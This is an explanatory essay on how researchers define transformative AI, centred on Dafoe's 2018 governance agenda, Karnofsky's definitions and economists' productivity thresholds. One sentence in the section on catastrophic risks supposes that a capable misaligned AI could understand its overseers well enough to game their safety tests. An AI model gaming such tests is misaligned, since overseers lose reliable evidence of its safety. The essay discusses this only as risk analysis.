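# Transformative AI: how it is defined, and how technical AI safety and AI governance research divide the work

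## What do researchers mean by transformative AI, AI safety and AI governance?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable of changing society on a very large scale. The term applies to any kind of machine that could have this effect. Two fields of research have formed around the prospect. Technical AI safety is research on how to build AI systems that are safe and beneficial. One part of it, alignment, deals with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. AI governance means both the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the research on them. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018) introduced all three ideas within a few pages, for researchers who were mostly new to the subject.

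### Defining AI by ability and by effect

Most of the older terms for very advanced AI describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Researchers who survey experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which in one version means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

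AGI is probably the hardest of these terms to define. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat it as a family of related concepts. They define their own version as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 expert survey that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second date is later partly because automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in one of the leading models of the day. Both sides largely agreed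 about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

Dafoe himself uses AGI to mean AI that can reason broadly across domains, which is less strict about the level of ability. By this definition, a system could be an AGI even if it reasoned less well than a human adult, and a set of specialised systems could be superhuman at many things without any of them being an AGI.

The term "transformative AI", which defines AI by its effects, came into use at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the term as background to the organisation's plan to make risks from AI a major priority that year. It defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.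 A funder wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky could set aside questions such as whether a machine might have human-like consciousness.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for preferring a term broader than AGI or superintelligence. First, a system with a few very strong abilities might bring benefits and risks quite different from those of a superintelligence, and a funder should care about those too. His example was an AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, without matching people at everything else. The second reason was his forecast of a 10% or higher chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which depended on there being many routes to it, including some that would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

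Dafoe reasoned similarly two years later. AI abilities in 2018 were very uneven, with game-playing programs far above human level at some games and far below it at others. He thought AGI was a useful concept for strategy only to the extent that its abilities would arrive together, have transformative consequences as a bundle, and come early in the sequence of powerful systems. He found the transformative consequences plausible but was less sure of the other two conditions, since AI for surveillance or hacking might well arrive long before any general system. People are also bad at recognising an important capability when they first see it. After Fleming discovered penicillin, for example, it took about ten years for a major funder to recognise that it was worth serious investment. Dafoe therefore tied his definition to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, which is a lower bar than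 Karnofsky's.

A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but a transformative system need not be superintelligent or even general. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that terms such as AGI focus most of the concern on human-like or sufficiently general systems, and that "transformative AI" had begun to gain ground among some scholars. Economists have since adopted the term. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list nine challenges for economics, including income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement on AI and the economy that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined and that uses the phrase "the economics of transformative AI". Wider use has not made the meaning clearer. Muehlhauser,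 in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered his organisation's definition took it to mean something much smaller than he and his colleagues intended.

### The 2018 agenda and its readers

Before turning to AI, Allan Dafoe studied war and peace, including why war has declined and how reputation and honour cause wars. By 2018 he directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of almost a dozen people at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017, and version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018.

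AI governance was a very young field. In an interview published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe recalled people at a conference in Asilomar saying that AI governance was about where AI safety had been two years earlier, when safety had only just become respectable. He repeated a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other was interested. He thought governance lagged because AI researchers are close to the technology and saw the problem first, while social scientists and policymakers are further from it.

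Dafoe meant the agenda to orient newcomers. It contains a very large number of questions, sorted into three clusters, and he deliberately gives no strong advice about which to work on. To show why the questions might be urgent, he asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include persuasion, cyber-operations, intelligence analysis or AI research. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe asks what the laboratory and governments should do. He uses "the AI governance problem" to mean preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

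Dafoe also reports that experts saw roughly a 10% chance of AI with radical effects within a decade and a 25% chance within two. But the survey question behind these figures was about ability rather than effects, specifically AI better than all humans at all tasks. Since less capable systems might also have radical effects, the figures if anything understate the chance. He adds that nobody had shown the respondents to be well calibrated, and that they were not experts in forecasting.

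In his preface, he explains why he concentrates on extreme risks. He does not claim that they are probable or necessarily the most important risks, and he calls the benefits of AI tremendous, with medicine and science among his examples. He gives risks more space than opportunities because anticipating them is often more urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people are loss averse (they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), so preventing harm does a lot for welfare. He favors extreme risks over moderate ones because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes. Many of them were in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Readers who do not share that priority can still use the agenda, though its selection of topics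 will look lopsided to them.

In the agenda, AI safety studies the technical questions of how people build AI, and AI governance studies the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. For example, the agenda describes an AI that was supposed to race a boat but found that it could collect its reward by driving in circles. Safety researchers would ask how to specify a goal so that the program actually races, while governance researchers would ask whether a company that discovers such a fault in a far more powerful product has the time and the incentive to fix it before release. Besides time and incentives, Dafoe lists training, resources and a suitable organisational home among the things that builders and users of advanced AI need. He also says that the two categories can be mutually exclusive and together cover all the work, a claim that needs separate discussion.

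### Four sources of catastrophic risk

Dafoe uses "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He describes four ways they could lead to catastrophe.

One is robust totalitarianism, a tyranny that AI makes very hard to dislodge. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. Autonomous weapons are the clearest example. A dictator who wants to crush a protest has always needed officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Weapons that the ruler could control with no other humans in the chain of command would remove that check.

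Great-power war could start because a state attacks early, expecting a rival's AI to give the rival a decisive advantage, or because a crisis escalates faster than people can manage. AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's confidence that it could strike back after being attacked. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers provide most of that confidence because they are hard to find, but Dafoe suggested in the interview that AI analysis of satellite images, undersea sensor data and social-network behaviour might reveal most of them. Hypersonic missiles would also shorten the time for deciding whether to retaliate. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has a reason to use them early.

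The third danger on Dafoe's list is the one most people associate with advanced AI. Broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss. The boat that went in circles is a harmless example of the same fault. Dafoe quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why the fault could become serious. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. A more capable system could affect more of the world. It might also understand its overseers well enough to game their tests, so passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a simple program. Dafoe thinks this risk is much greater if laboratories and countries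 are racing, since safety measures plausibly take time and money.

Even if the world avoids all of that, Dafoe still worries that competition will slowly erode what people value. Each actor must repeatedly choose between pursuing what it ultimately cares about and adapting to the competition to keep its wealth and power. He gives the example of countries where AI has displaced many workers. Their governments might want to tax profitable AI companies to pay for retraining and redistribution. But if the companies can move abroad, each government has a reason to cut their taxes instead, and all of them may end up with weaker welfare states than they want.

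Only the misalignment risk, as Dafoe states it, requires broadly superhuman AI. When Wiblin asked what he would say to people who think superintelligence is far away, he said in part, "Let's forget about superintelligence." He argued that even if the technology stopped improving in 2018, more data, sensors and computing power could be enough for mass surveillance, robotic repression and the exposure of missile submarines. He presented these as plausible but gave no probabilities. They show why an effect-based definition is useful, since most of the listed risks remain even for a reader who doubts that AGI will ever arrive.

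### Why the agenda treats them as externalities

A negative externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who caused it. Pollution is the usual example. Dafoe lists the Deepwater Horizon oil spill among cases of firms that pursued profit at other people's expense. The firm keeps what it saves by running a risk, but people along the coast share the damage if there is a spill.

He puts all four of his risks under this heading. Citizens of a surveillance state did not choose the system that monitors them. A nuclear war between two powers would kill people in countries that were not involved in the conflict, and a misaligned superhuman system would endanger everyone, including people not yet born. In value erosion, competitors harm one another, because each one that gives up a value to stay ahead increases the pressure on the rest to do the same.

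The concept applies even when the people responsible might also suffer, as they would if a laboratory caused human extinction. A developer deciding how cautious to be has a selfish reason to count only its own share of the possible harm. If it would bear a hundredth of the loss, it has reason to spend on caution as though the loss were a hundredth of its real size. This is why Dafoe expects markets to neglect such risks, and part of why he thought the whole subject so neglected in 2018.

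Governments handle many ordinary externalities with taxes, regulation and lawsuits. Dafoe argues that these tools work less well here because the harms may be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. One country cannot easily regulate another's laboratories, and future generations cannot sue. He concludes that building the right institutions, in which he includes norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the four risks, and that without them it might take a technical miracle to come through safely. This is a strong claim, even with "plausibly", and his only support for it at that point is that the risks are externalities. That is a reason to want better institutions, but it does not show that they would be enough if the technical problem of alignment turned out to be very hard.

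## What counts as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power?

Dafoe counts as transformative any advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A system can qualify before anyone has used it for anything important, because the definition says "could". The "or" means that one kind of change is enough, so a system that upset the military balance but left incomes unchanged would still qualify. "Radical" sets how large the change must be, and it is the hardest word in the definition to define precisely.

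### How large "radical" is

In a footnote, Dafoe places his definition of "transformative" between the extremes of how people were using the word, but he gives no number for it. At the high end, they meant a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's threshold and which Dafoe calls revolutionary impact. At the low end, they meant the mundane reorganisation of industries, as when banks replace branches with apps.

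He admits that this involves a trade-off. A broad concept lets researchers learn from and contribute to the wider discussion of AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutions. It may also distract them from the most important effects and dilute their work. He chose a middle position because many large effects short of a revolution deserve attention, and because enormous changes can start with something that seems minor. He points out that few people who saw the first domesticated plants or an early steam engine would have thought they were looking at a revolution.

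In the agenda's introduction, Dafoe writes of AI transforming welfare, wealth or power to an extent comparable to the nuclear revolution (the change that nuclear weapons made to world politics) "or even the industrial revolution". The "even" suggests that he regards the nuclear revolution as the smaller of the two. If so, the nuclear revolution is a good example of a change that is radical but not revolutionary in his sense.

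Dafoe allows for a radical change to come from small improvements in cost or performance that add up until they transform industries and the world order. He thinks AI with no especially novel abilities could displace enough workers to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. He sets no time limit for the change. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes from history that general purpose technologies (those with many uses and wide spillovers, such as electricity) usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. A change could therefore be radical even if no single year of it looked unusual.

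### What the three dimensions cover

The agenda's category of welfare includes health, happiness and relief from disease and poverty. Life expectancy at birth is probably the most useful single measure of health over long periods, because hunger, infection, violence and accidents all lower it. Life-satisfaction surveys come closer to what many people mean by welfare, but they are recent and hard to compare across cultures. *The pursuit of well being metrics and evidence* warns that the evidence historians would want about past well-being may not exist, and argues that measures of material wealth alone often mislead.

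Wealth covers both how much a society produces and who gets it. Gross domestic product (GDP) per person measures production. For distribution, Dafoe emphasises the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. He expects human-level AI to make this share ever smaller. Inequality would then rise, because capital is spread much more unequally than the ability to work. A country's GDP could double while most of its households gained nothing.

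Power is the most varied of the three and the hardest to measure. Between states, much depends on whether attacking or defending takes more resources. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and he expects such technologies to make a world of several great powers more stable. AI that made computer networks easier to break into but no easier to protect would tend to have the opposite effect. The most extreme shift in power would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

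Power also shifts between states and their own citizens. Dafoe says that whether a government is liberal and democratic depends on several things, including who controls economic assets and what tools exist for surveillance, repression and persuasion. Some tools could favour citizens. For example, he imagines software that could find and coordinate American voters who would back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate agreed to do the same. The share of people living in democracies is a crude measure of this kind of power, because it would not change if a government kept its elections but watched its opponents much more closely.

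Power can also shift between firms and the public. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that there was effectively one search engine, one social network and one online marketplace, and that such "superstar" firms were plausibly lowering labour's share of income. Market shares and profits can show how concentrated an industry is, but they are a weaker guide to how much influence its firms have over governments.

### How big the industrial revolution was

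Muehlhauser (2017), in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, tried to quantify the largest kind of change. He listed aspects of human well-being, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and charted the resulting six measures up to 2000. Life expectancy belongs to Dafoe's welfare dimension; GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty belong to wealth; and war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy belong to power. Energy use per person fits under wealth or power.

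Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, as a stand-in for technology in general. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

Before industrialisation, average life expectancy worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a gain more than seven times the earlier five-year range. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800. It then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000, at least a thirtyfold increase over two centuries. In 1800, the first year covered by the dataset, only 0.69% of people lived in a democracy. All three measures began to improve sharply soon after 1800.

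In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser notes that the jump still appears on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth can also look flat for centuries and then shoot up on an ordinary graph, but on a logarithmic scale it would be a straight line. So if the estimates are roughly right, the growth rate did change.

Nothing else in recorded history comes close on these measures. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and even that did not change the long-term trends. He guesses that he would begin to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity, though he calls that figure somewhat arbitrary. He adds that global authoritarian rule might do comparable damage to well-being with far fewer deaths.

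The exercise is rough, since the pre-modern estimates are uncertain and the figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. Muehlhauser also assumes that the industrial revolution caused most of the change, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong". He found no usable long-run data on how people felt about their lives or on their social relationships. This is a serious gap for a study of welfare, since people may adapt to their circumstances. In the companion post, he doubts that reported well-being rose as dramatically as the other measures.

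For Dafoe's definition, the study is most useful for setting an upper limit on where radical change begins, since a change of this size is revolutionary. Much smaller changes might also count. A universal cure for cancer would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but Muehlhauser cites an estimate that it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less elsewhere. That is less than a tenth of the 36-year gain, and reasonable people could disagree about whether such a cure is radical under Dafoe's footnote.

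### Scoring four older technologies

Applying the definition to technologies whose effects are already known shows how it works. The scores below are judgements, since no agreed scale exists.

| Technology | Welfare | Wealth | Power | Radical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Small so far, catastrophic in a large war | Small | Radical | Yes, through power alone |
| Electricity | Radical | Radical | Large | Yes |
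| Penicillin | Large, perhaps radical | Small | Small | Arguably, through welfare |
| Early steam engines | Small | Small | Small | Not visibly |
| Mature steam power | Radical, after a delay | Radical | Radical | Yes |

Nuclear weapons changed what a great power could threaten and what it risked by going to war, but their existence would have been hard to infer from the world's life expectancy and GDP figures in 1960. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* notes that most people would call their effect on warfare and international relations transformative, even though they have too few uses to be a general purpose technology. Dafoe's test requires a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. If it required all three, nuclear weapons would fail it on the record so far, which would be strange for a definition meant to include world-changing technology.

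Electricity changed almost every part of daily life, and societies now depend on it so heavily that giving it up would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. The same paper argues that electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation the way farming did. Its effects therefore fall well within the range Dafoe had in mind, greater than the reorganisation of industries but smaller than a revolution.

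Penicillin is harder to classify. It made many deadly bacterial infections treatable, but clean water, vaccines and better food were also lengthening lives, so its share of the gain is hard to isolate. The answer also depends on whether we credit it with the antibiotics that followed. On a strict view, penicillin was only one part of a radical change that came from modern medicine as a whole.

A technology's score can depend heavily on when it is scored, as with the steam engine. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing. In eighteenth-century Britain, early engines mostly pumped water out of mines, so an observer at the time would have had little reason to score them highly on anything. Dafoe makes the same point in a later chapter with a cumbersome printing press,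 a slow prototype railway and a huge computer that was hard to program.

Mature steam power may not deserve its high scores, even in hindsight. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine mattered on its own, and the industrial revolution seems to have come from a cluster of technologies interacting with other changes in society. Anyone who scores an AI system will have the same difficulty, because its effects will depend on the businesses, laws and other inventions around it.

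### Did Dafoe later raise the bar?

That later chapter is "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses" (2022), which opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. In 2018 Dafoe wrote of AI changing welfare, wealth or power to an extent "comparable to" the nuclear or industrial revolution. The chapter replaces "comparable to" with "greater than", and "welfare, wealth, or power" with "welfare, wealth, and power". Taken alone, the new wording seems to set a much stricter test, since a technology would have to change all three more than the industrial revolution did.

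But that sentence is a forecast of what AI might do in the coming decades, not a definition. For the term "transformative AI", the chapter quotes the 2018 definition unchanged, alongside Karnofsky's, so the threshold stayed the same.

Dafoe's description of the possible impact became bolder, though less than the new wording suggests. The 2018 agenda already said that superintelligence would bring changes more profound than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The chapter's survey figures are slightly more cautious than the agenda's, with an 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade and 22% within two. The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded the question differently.

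### Problems with the definition

Defining transformative AI as AI that causes radical change seems almost circular, because "transformative" means much the same thing. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would count as radical and find the definition ambiguous. It also fails a standard that Dafoe himself sets for forecasting targets in an appendix to the agenda, which is that they be unambiguous and publicly observable, so that nobody has to ask the forecaster afterwards what they meant.

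The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that Dafoe wanted the definition to point researchers towards a range of problems, not to settle bets. A vague word can do that if it has clear cases on either side. For example, nuclear weapons count as radical and a new kind of banking app does not. The agenda's historical comparisons also make "radical" more specific than a bare synonym would be. The definition therefore serves Dafoe's purpose, but two people who agree that transformative AI is twenty years away may be expecting very different things. Forecasters need a stricter definition, which they can get by choosing a measure and a date, such as a halving of the labour share within ten years.

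Welfare, wealth and power can also move in opposite directions. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably as agriculture spread from about 10,000 BCE, with more people living under strict hierarchies or in slavery, while incomes and technology slowly improved. Early industrial England may be another case. In a 2022 post for the London School of Economics, Gallardo-Albarrán warns that workers' health and working hours did not necessarily improve as material living standards rose.

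However, not all the English evidence points to harm. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong combined several aspects of welfare into one measure. According to the think tank AIER, they found that living standards stagnated or fell slightly in the late eighteenth century, but that welfare rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850, faster than the 32% rise in GDP per person. The University of Leeds notes in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that some economic historians see industrialisation as the cure for workers' poverty rather than its cause. Whether the effect on welfare was positive or negative depends a good deal on which decades one looks at.

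Dafoe's definition handles such conflicts because it covers change for better or worse and doesn't add the dimensions together. A technology that made a country richer and its people sicker could qualify on both wealth and welfare. The internal combustion engine, which Dafoe discusses in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, brought fast offensive warfare, strategic bombers and climate change along with its obvious benefits. One can call it transformative without working out the net effect. The disadvantage is that the label doesn't show whether a development is welcome, although "transformative" often sounds like praise in everyday speech.

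The definition leaves open whose welfare counts. Muehlhauser's averages cover the whole world, so they can rise while some groups do badly. He also left out animals for simplicity, though he said he would like to study other beings whose interests matter morally. Including farmed animals might make the last two centuries look much worse. It is also unclear how many people a change must affect. If AI ruined the economy of one small country, the effect there would certainly be radical.

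Dafoe could answer that the comparisons with the nuclear and industrial revolutions imply a change on a world scale. On animals and other disputes about value, he treats what people want, and ought to want, from AI as a separate research subject. It makes sense to leave that subject out of the definition, so that people who disagree about welfare can study the same technologies together. They will sometimes disagree about whether a change was large, and better data alone will not resolve that.

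The last worry is that the word "could" makes the definition too broad, since almost any capable system might contribute to a radical change through some chain of events. Dafoe's restriction to advanced AI excludes the systems of 2018, but few of the much more capable ones that came later.

Still, a definition for people who want to prepare has to cover potential effects, because they need to prepare before the actual effects occur. Experts can badly misjudge what is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they built an aeroplane. Dafoe also argues that the mere belief that AI has great military or economic potential could lead governments to take control of its development and start a heavily funded race. This could happen even if the technology later fell short of expectations.

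The word "could" in Dafoe's definition sets no minimum probability. A 30% chance of upsetting nuclear deterrence and a one-in-a-million chance both satisfy it, but only the first would justify reorganising a government's defence policy. The probability depends on people as well as machines. According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, whether mass surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian rule is more a matter of politics than of technology. Anyone who calls a system transformative in Dafoe's sense should therefore also say how the change would come about and how likely it is.

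## How do other definitions of transformative AI draw the line?

Dafoe placed his threshold between the reorganisation of a few industries and a new industrial revolution. Among other writers' definitions, the strictest require a change as large as the industrial revolution, or machines that can do all paid work, while the loosest only requires a system to handle more than one narrow task. Any ranking of these definitions is rough, because some are based on abilities, some on growth rates and some on how historians later judge the change.

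### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's definition, with its comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, is probably the best known. Karnofsky thought that it left a lot to individual judgement, so he added a more detailed version in the same post. Under the detailed version, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, which later gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
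- AI systems that could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both. They would have to do so without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The condition "without human help" concerns what the systems could do, regardless of how people use them. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well make faster progress by working alongside such systems. He included the condition to distinguish the systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

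Unlike the rest of the list, the criterion on jobs and wages sets a level of ability and a price. A system that could do the work cheaply enough would meet it at once, even if nobody had lost a job and employers took decades to adopt it. The date used to define the jobs also matters, because people move into new jobs as machines take over tasks, so a test based on current jobs would keep changing. Counting jobs can also produce a different result from counting wages. Pay is much higher in rich countries, so AI that could do most of their office work might cover half of the world's wages but well under half of its jobs.

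Karnofsky said that neither version strictly implies the other, although he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the general one. An exception could arise if, for example, governments kept AI out of most occupations by law. A system might then be able to do most jobs without causing any great transition. He also considered it a borderline case if AI greatly reduced the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, and whether he would call that transformative would depend on how it played out.

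Muehlhauser thought talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" might be part of why so many readers underestimated the definition. The phrase sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. People who use it count later waves of technology, such as electrification and computing, as the second and third revolutions. On Muehlhauser's charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than either of these, so a fourth revolution of their size would fall well short of Karnofsky's threshold.

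According to a footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's own site, the organisation saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less lock in the full impact within the next few decades, though it did not necessarily expect that impact to arrive by then. The footnote compares this to the industrial revolution, whose effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened. This qualification is sensible for a funder that wants to act while the outcome is still open, but it makes the definition very hard to apply. An observer with perfect statistics in 1810 would have seen little sign of the coming effects, and even now nobody can show that they were already inevitable.

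In a study of American attitudes to AI, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used nearly the same threshold: advanced AI whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution".

### The productivity test

Economists have proposed a numerical threshold based on growth in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this measure in a research agenda that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the working paper, they call AI transformative if it raises this growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. They suggest AI could do so by leading to radically new goods, services or production processes, by making cognitive labour far more abundant relative to other inputs, or by creating new kinds of economic organisation.

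Nobody observes total factor productivity directly. RAND describes it as the growth left over after accounting for increases in hours worked and in the stock of capital. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours worked)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital receives a third of national income. Total factor productivity then grew by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. If a firm merely buys more machines for each worker, output per worker rises, but the formula attributes the gain to capital.

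The multiples make a large difference over time. When growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. If the historical average is 1% a year, productivity doubles in about 69 years at that rate, 23 years at 3%, and 14 years at 5%. Over thirty years, it would grow to about 1.35 times its starting level at 1%, nearly 2.5 times at 3%, and about 4.5 times at 5%. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) considers a smaller increase, a sustained rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, which is a multiple of about 1.5.

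The test is precise, but less so than it looks, because the historical average depends on the country and the period. Growth of 2% a year is four times an average of 0.5% but only twice an average of 1%. Growth of 4% against an average of 1% meets the lower end of the test's range but not the upper end. A forecaster can specify these details in a sentence or two, but would find it much harder to make "comparable to the industrial revolution" as precise.

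The productivity test measures speed, and without a minimum duration it is much easier to pass than Karnofsky's. Standard estimates, such as those of the economic historian Angus Maddison, put the rise in world GDP per person between 1800 and 2000 at about tenfold, an average of about 1.2% a year, though the series that Muehlhauser charted shows a considerably larger rise. Productivity would take about 46 years to rise tenfold at 5% a year, and about 77 years at 3%. The comparison is loose, since GDP per person and total factor productivity are different measures, but it suggests that growth at the economists' threshold would have to last roughly that long to add up to a change of Karnofsky's size. Five years of growth at 5% would raise productivity by only about 28%.

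### Other economic thresholds

Korinek, who co-wrote that agenda, and Philip Trammell look for a break with the past instead in their review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In rich countries, the growth rate of output per person and labour's share of income have long been fairly steady. Trammell and Korinek say that AI may be transformative in the sense that it breaks one or both of these patterns. They set no numerical threshold, but their definition, unlike the productivity test, would include AI that sharply cut labour's share of income even if growth stayed the same.

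The two tests could also disagree when growth is very fast. In a later version of the review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower the labour share. Much of this growth might come from a rapidly expanding stock of machines. Once nearly all income goes to capital, the formula above subtracts nearly all growth in capital from growth in output. In the extreme case, the economy could grow faster than ever before while total factor productivity barely changed.

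Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define "explosive growth", a much higher bar, as roughly ten times historical rates, or 30% a year for global GDP. At that pace the world economy would double in under three years. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* disputes this prospect, and its title shows that people can expect transformative growth while rejecting explosive growth.

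*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that would let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and so fully automate human labour "if implemented". The definition requires only this ability, not any particular rate of economic growth. The paper suggests that after full automation, output might grow almost as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year, although energy supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow progress.

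### What productivity leaves out

A technology can change who holds power without making the economy more productive. For example, AI that revealed the position of every missile submarine could upset nuclear deterrence and leave productivity unchanged. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the open questions that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors list include how transformative AI would reshape deterrence and the balance of power, and whether a single AI system would dominate. But AI that changed only those things would not meet their threshold for transformative AI.

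The productivity test also doesn't measure who gains. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise several relevant papers from a 2025 conference in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. In a model by Athey and Morton, a country that imports AI from monopolistic suppliers can become worse off even though the AI raises productivity, because its workers lose jobs and the suppliers take much of the gain. In Restrepo's long-run model, labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some economic role. Either outcome is compatible with passing the productivity test, as is one in which everyone gets richer.

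Some benefits hardly show up in the statistics. At the same conference, Coyle and Poquiz argued that GDP misses digital goods with a price of zero and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Total factor productivity has the same gaps because it is calculated from measured output. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, points out that when a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards its cost of production and its contribution to measured GDP collapses. Patients benefit as much as before, and probably more of them can afford the drug. AI that discovered many such medicines might transform welfare in Dafoe's sense and still fail the productivity test.

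Better price statistics might not fully solve this. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes a hypothetical economy where GDP grows at only 1.5% a year despite full automation. The slow growth has a different cause from statisticians' usual worry, which is that they undercount a new good because some buyers would have paid more than its first price. The example shows that slow measured growth is logically compatible with full automation, but it isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

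Productivity measures can also overstate AI's benefits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains. If AI made manipulative advertising cheaper to produce, for instance, measured productivity could rise while consumers were no better off.

Measured productivity gains may also arrive late. The same paper describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms adopting a general purpose technology may first have to spend heavily on reorganising work, and official statistics initially miss much of this investment. So for years, a technology could be well on its way to transforming the economy and still fail the test that Brynjolfsson helped to write.

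### Three levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone seek a definition that covers both nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution without treating them as the same kind of event. They conclude from the history of technology that transformative changes all involve what they call practically irreversible change in the course of human life and progress.

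They take a change to be irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because it is hard to be sure that anything is irreversible in theory. They ask instead whether any motivated group could reverse the change with the will, knowledge and resources available after it has happened.

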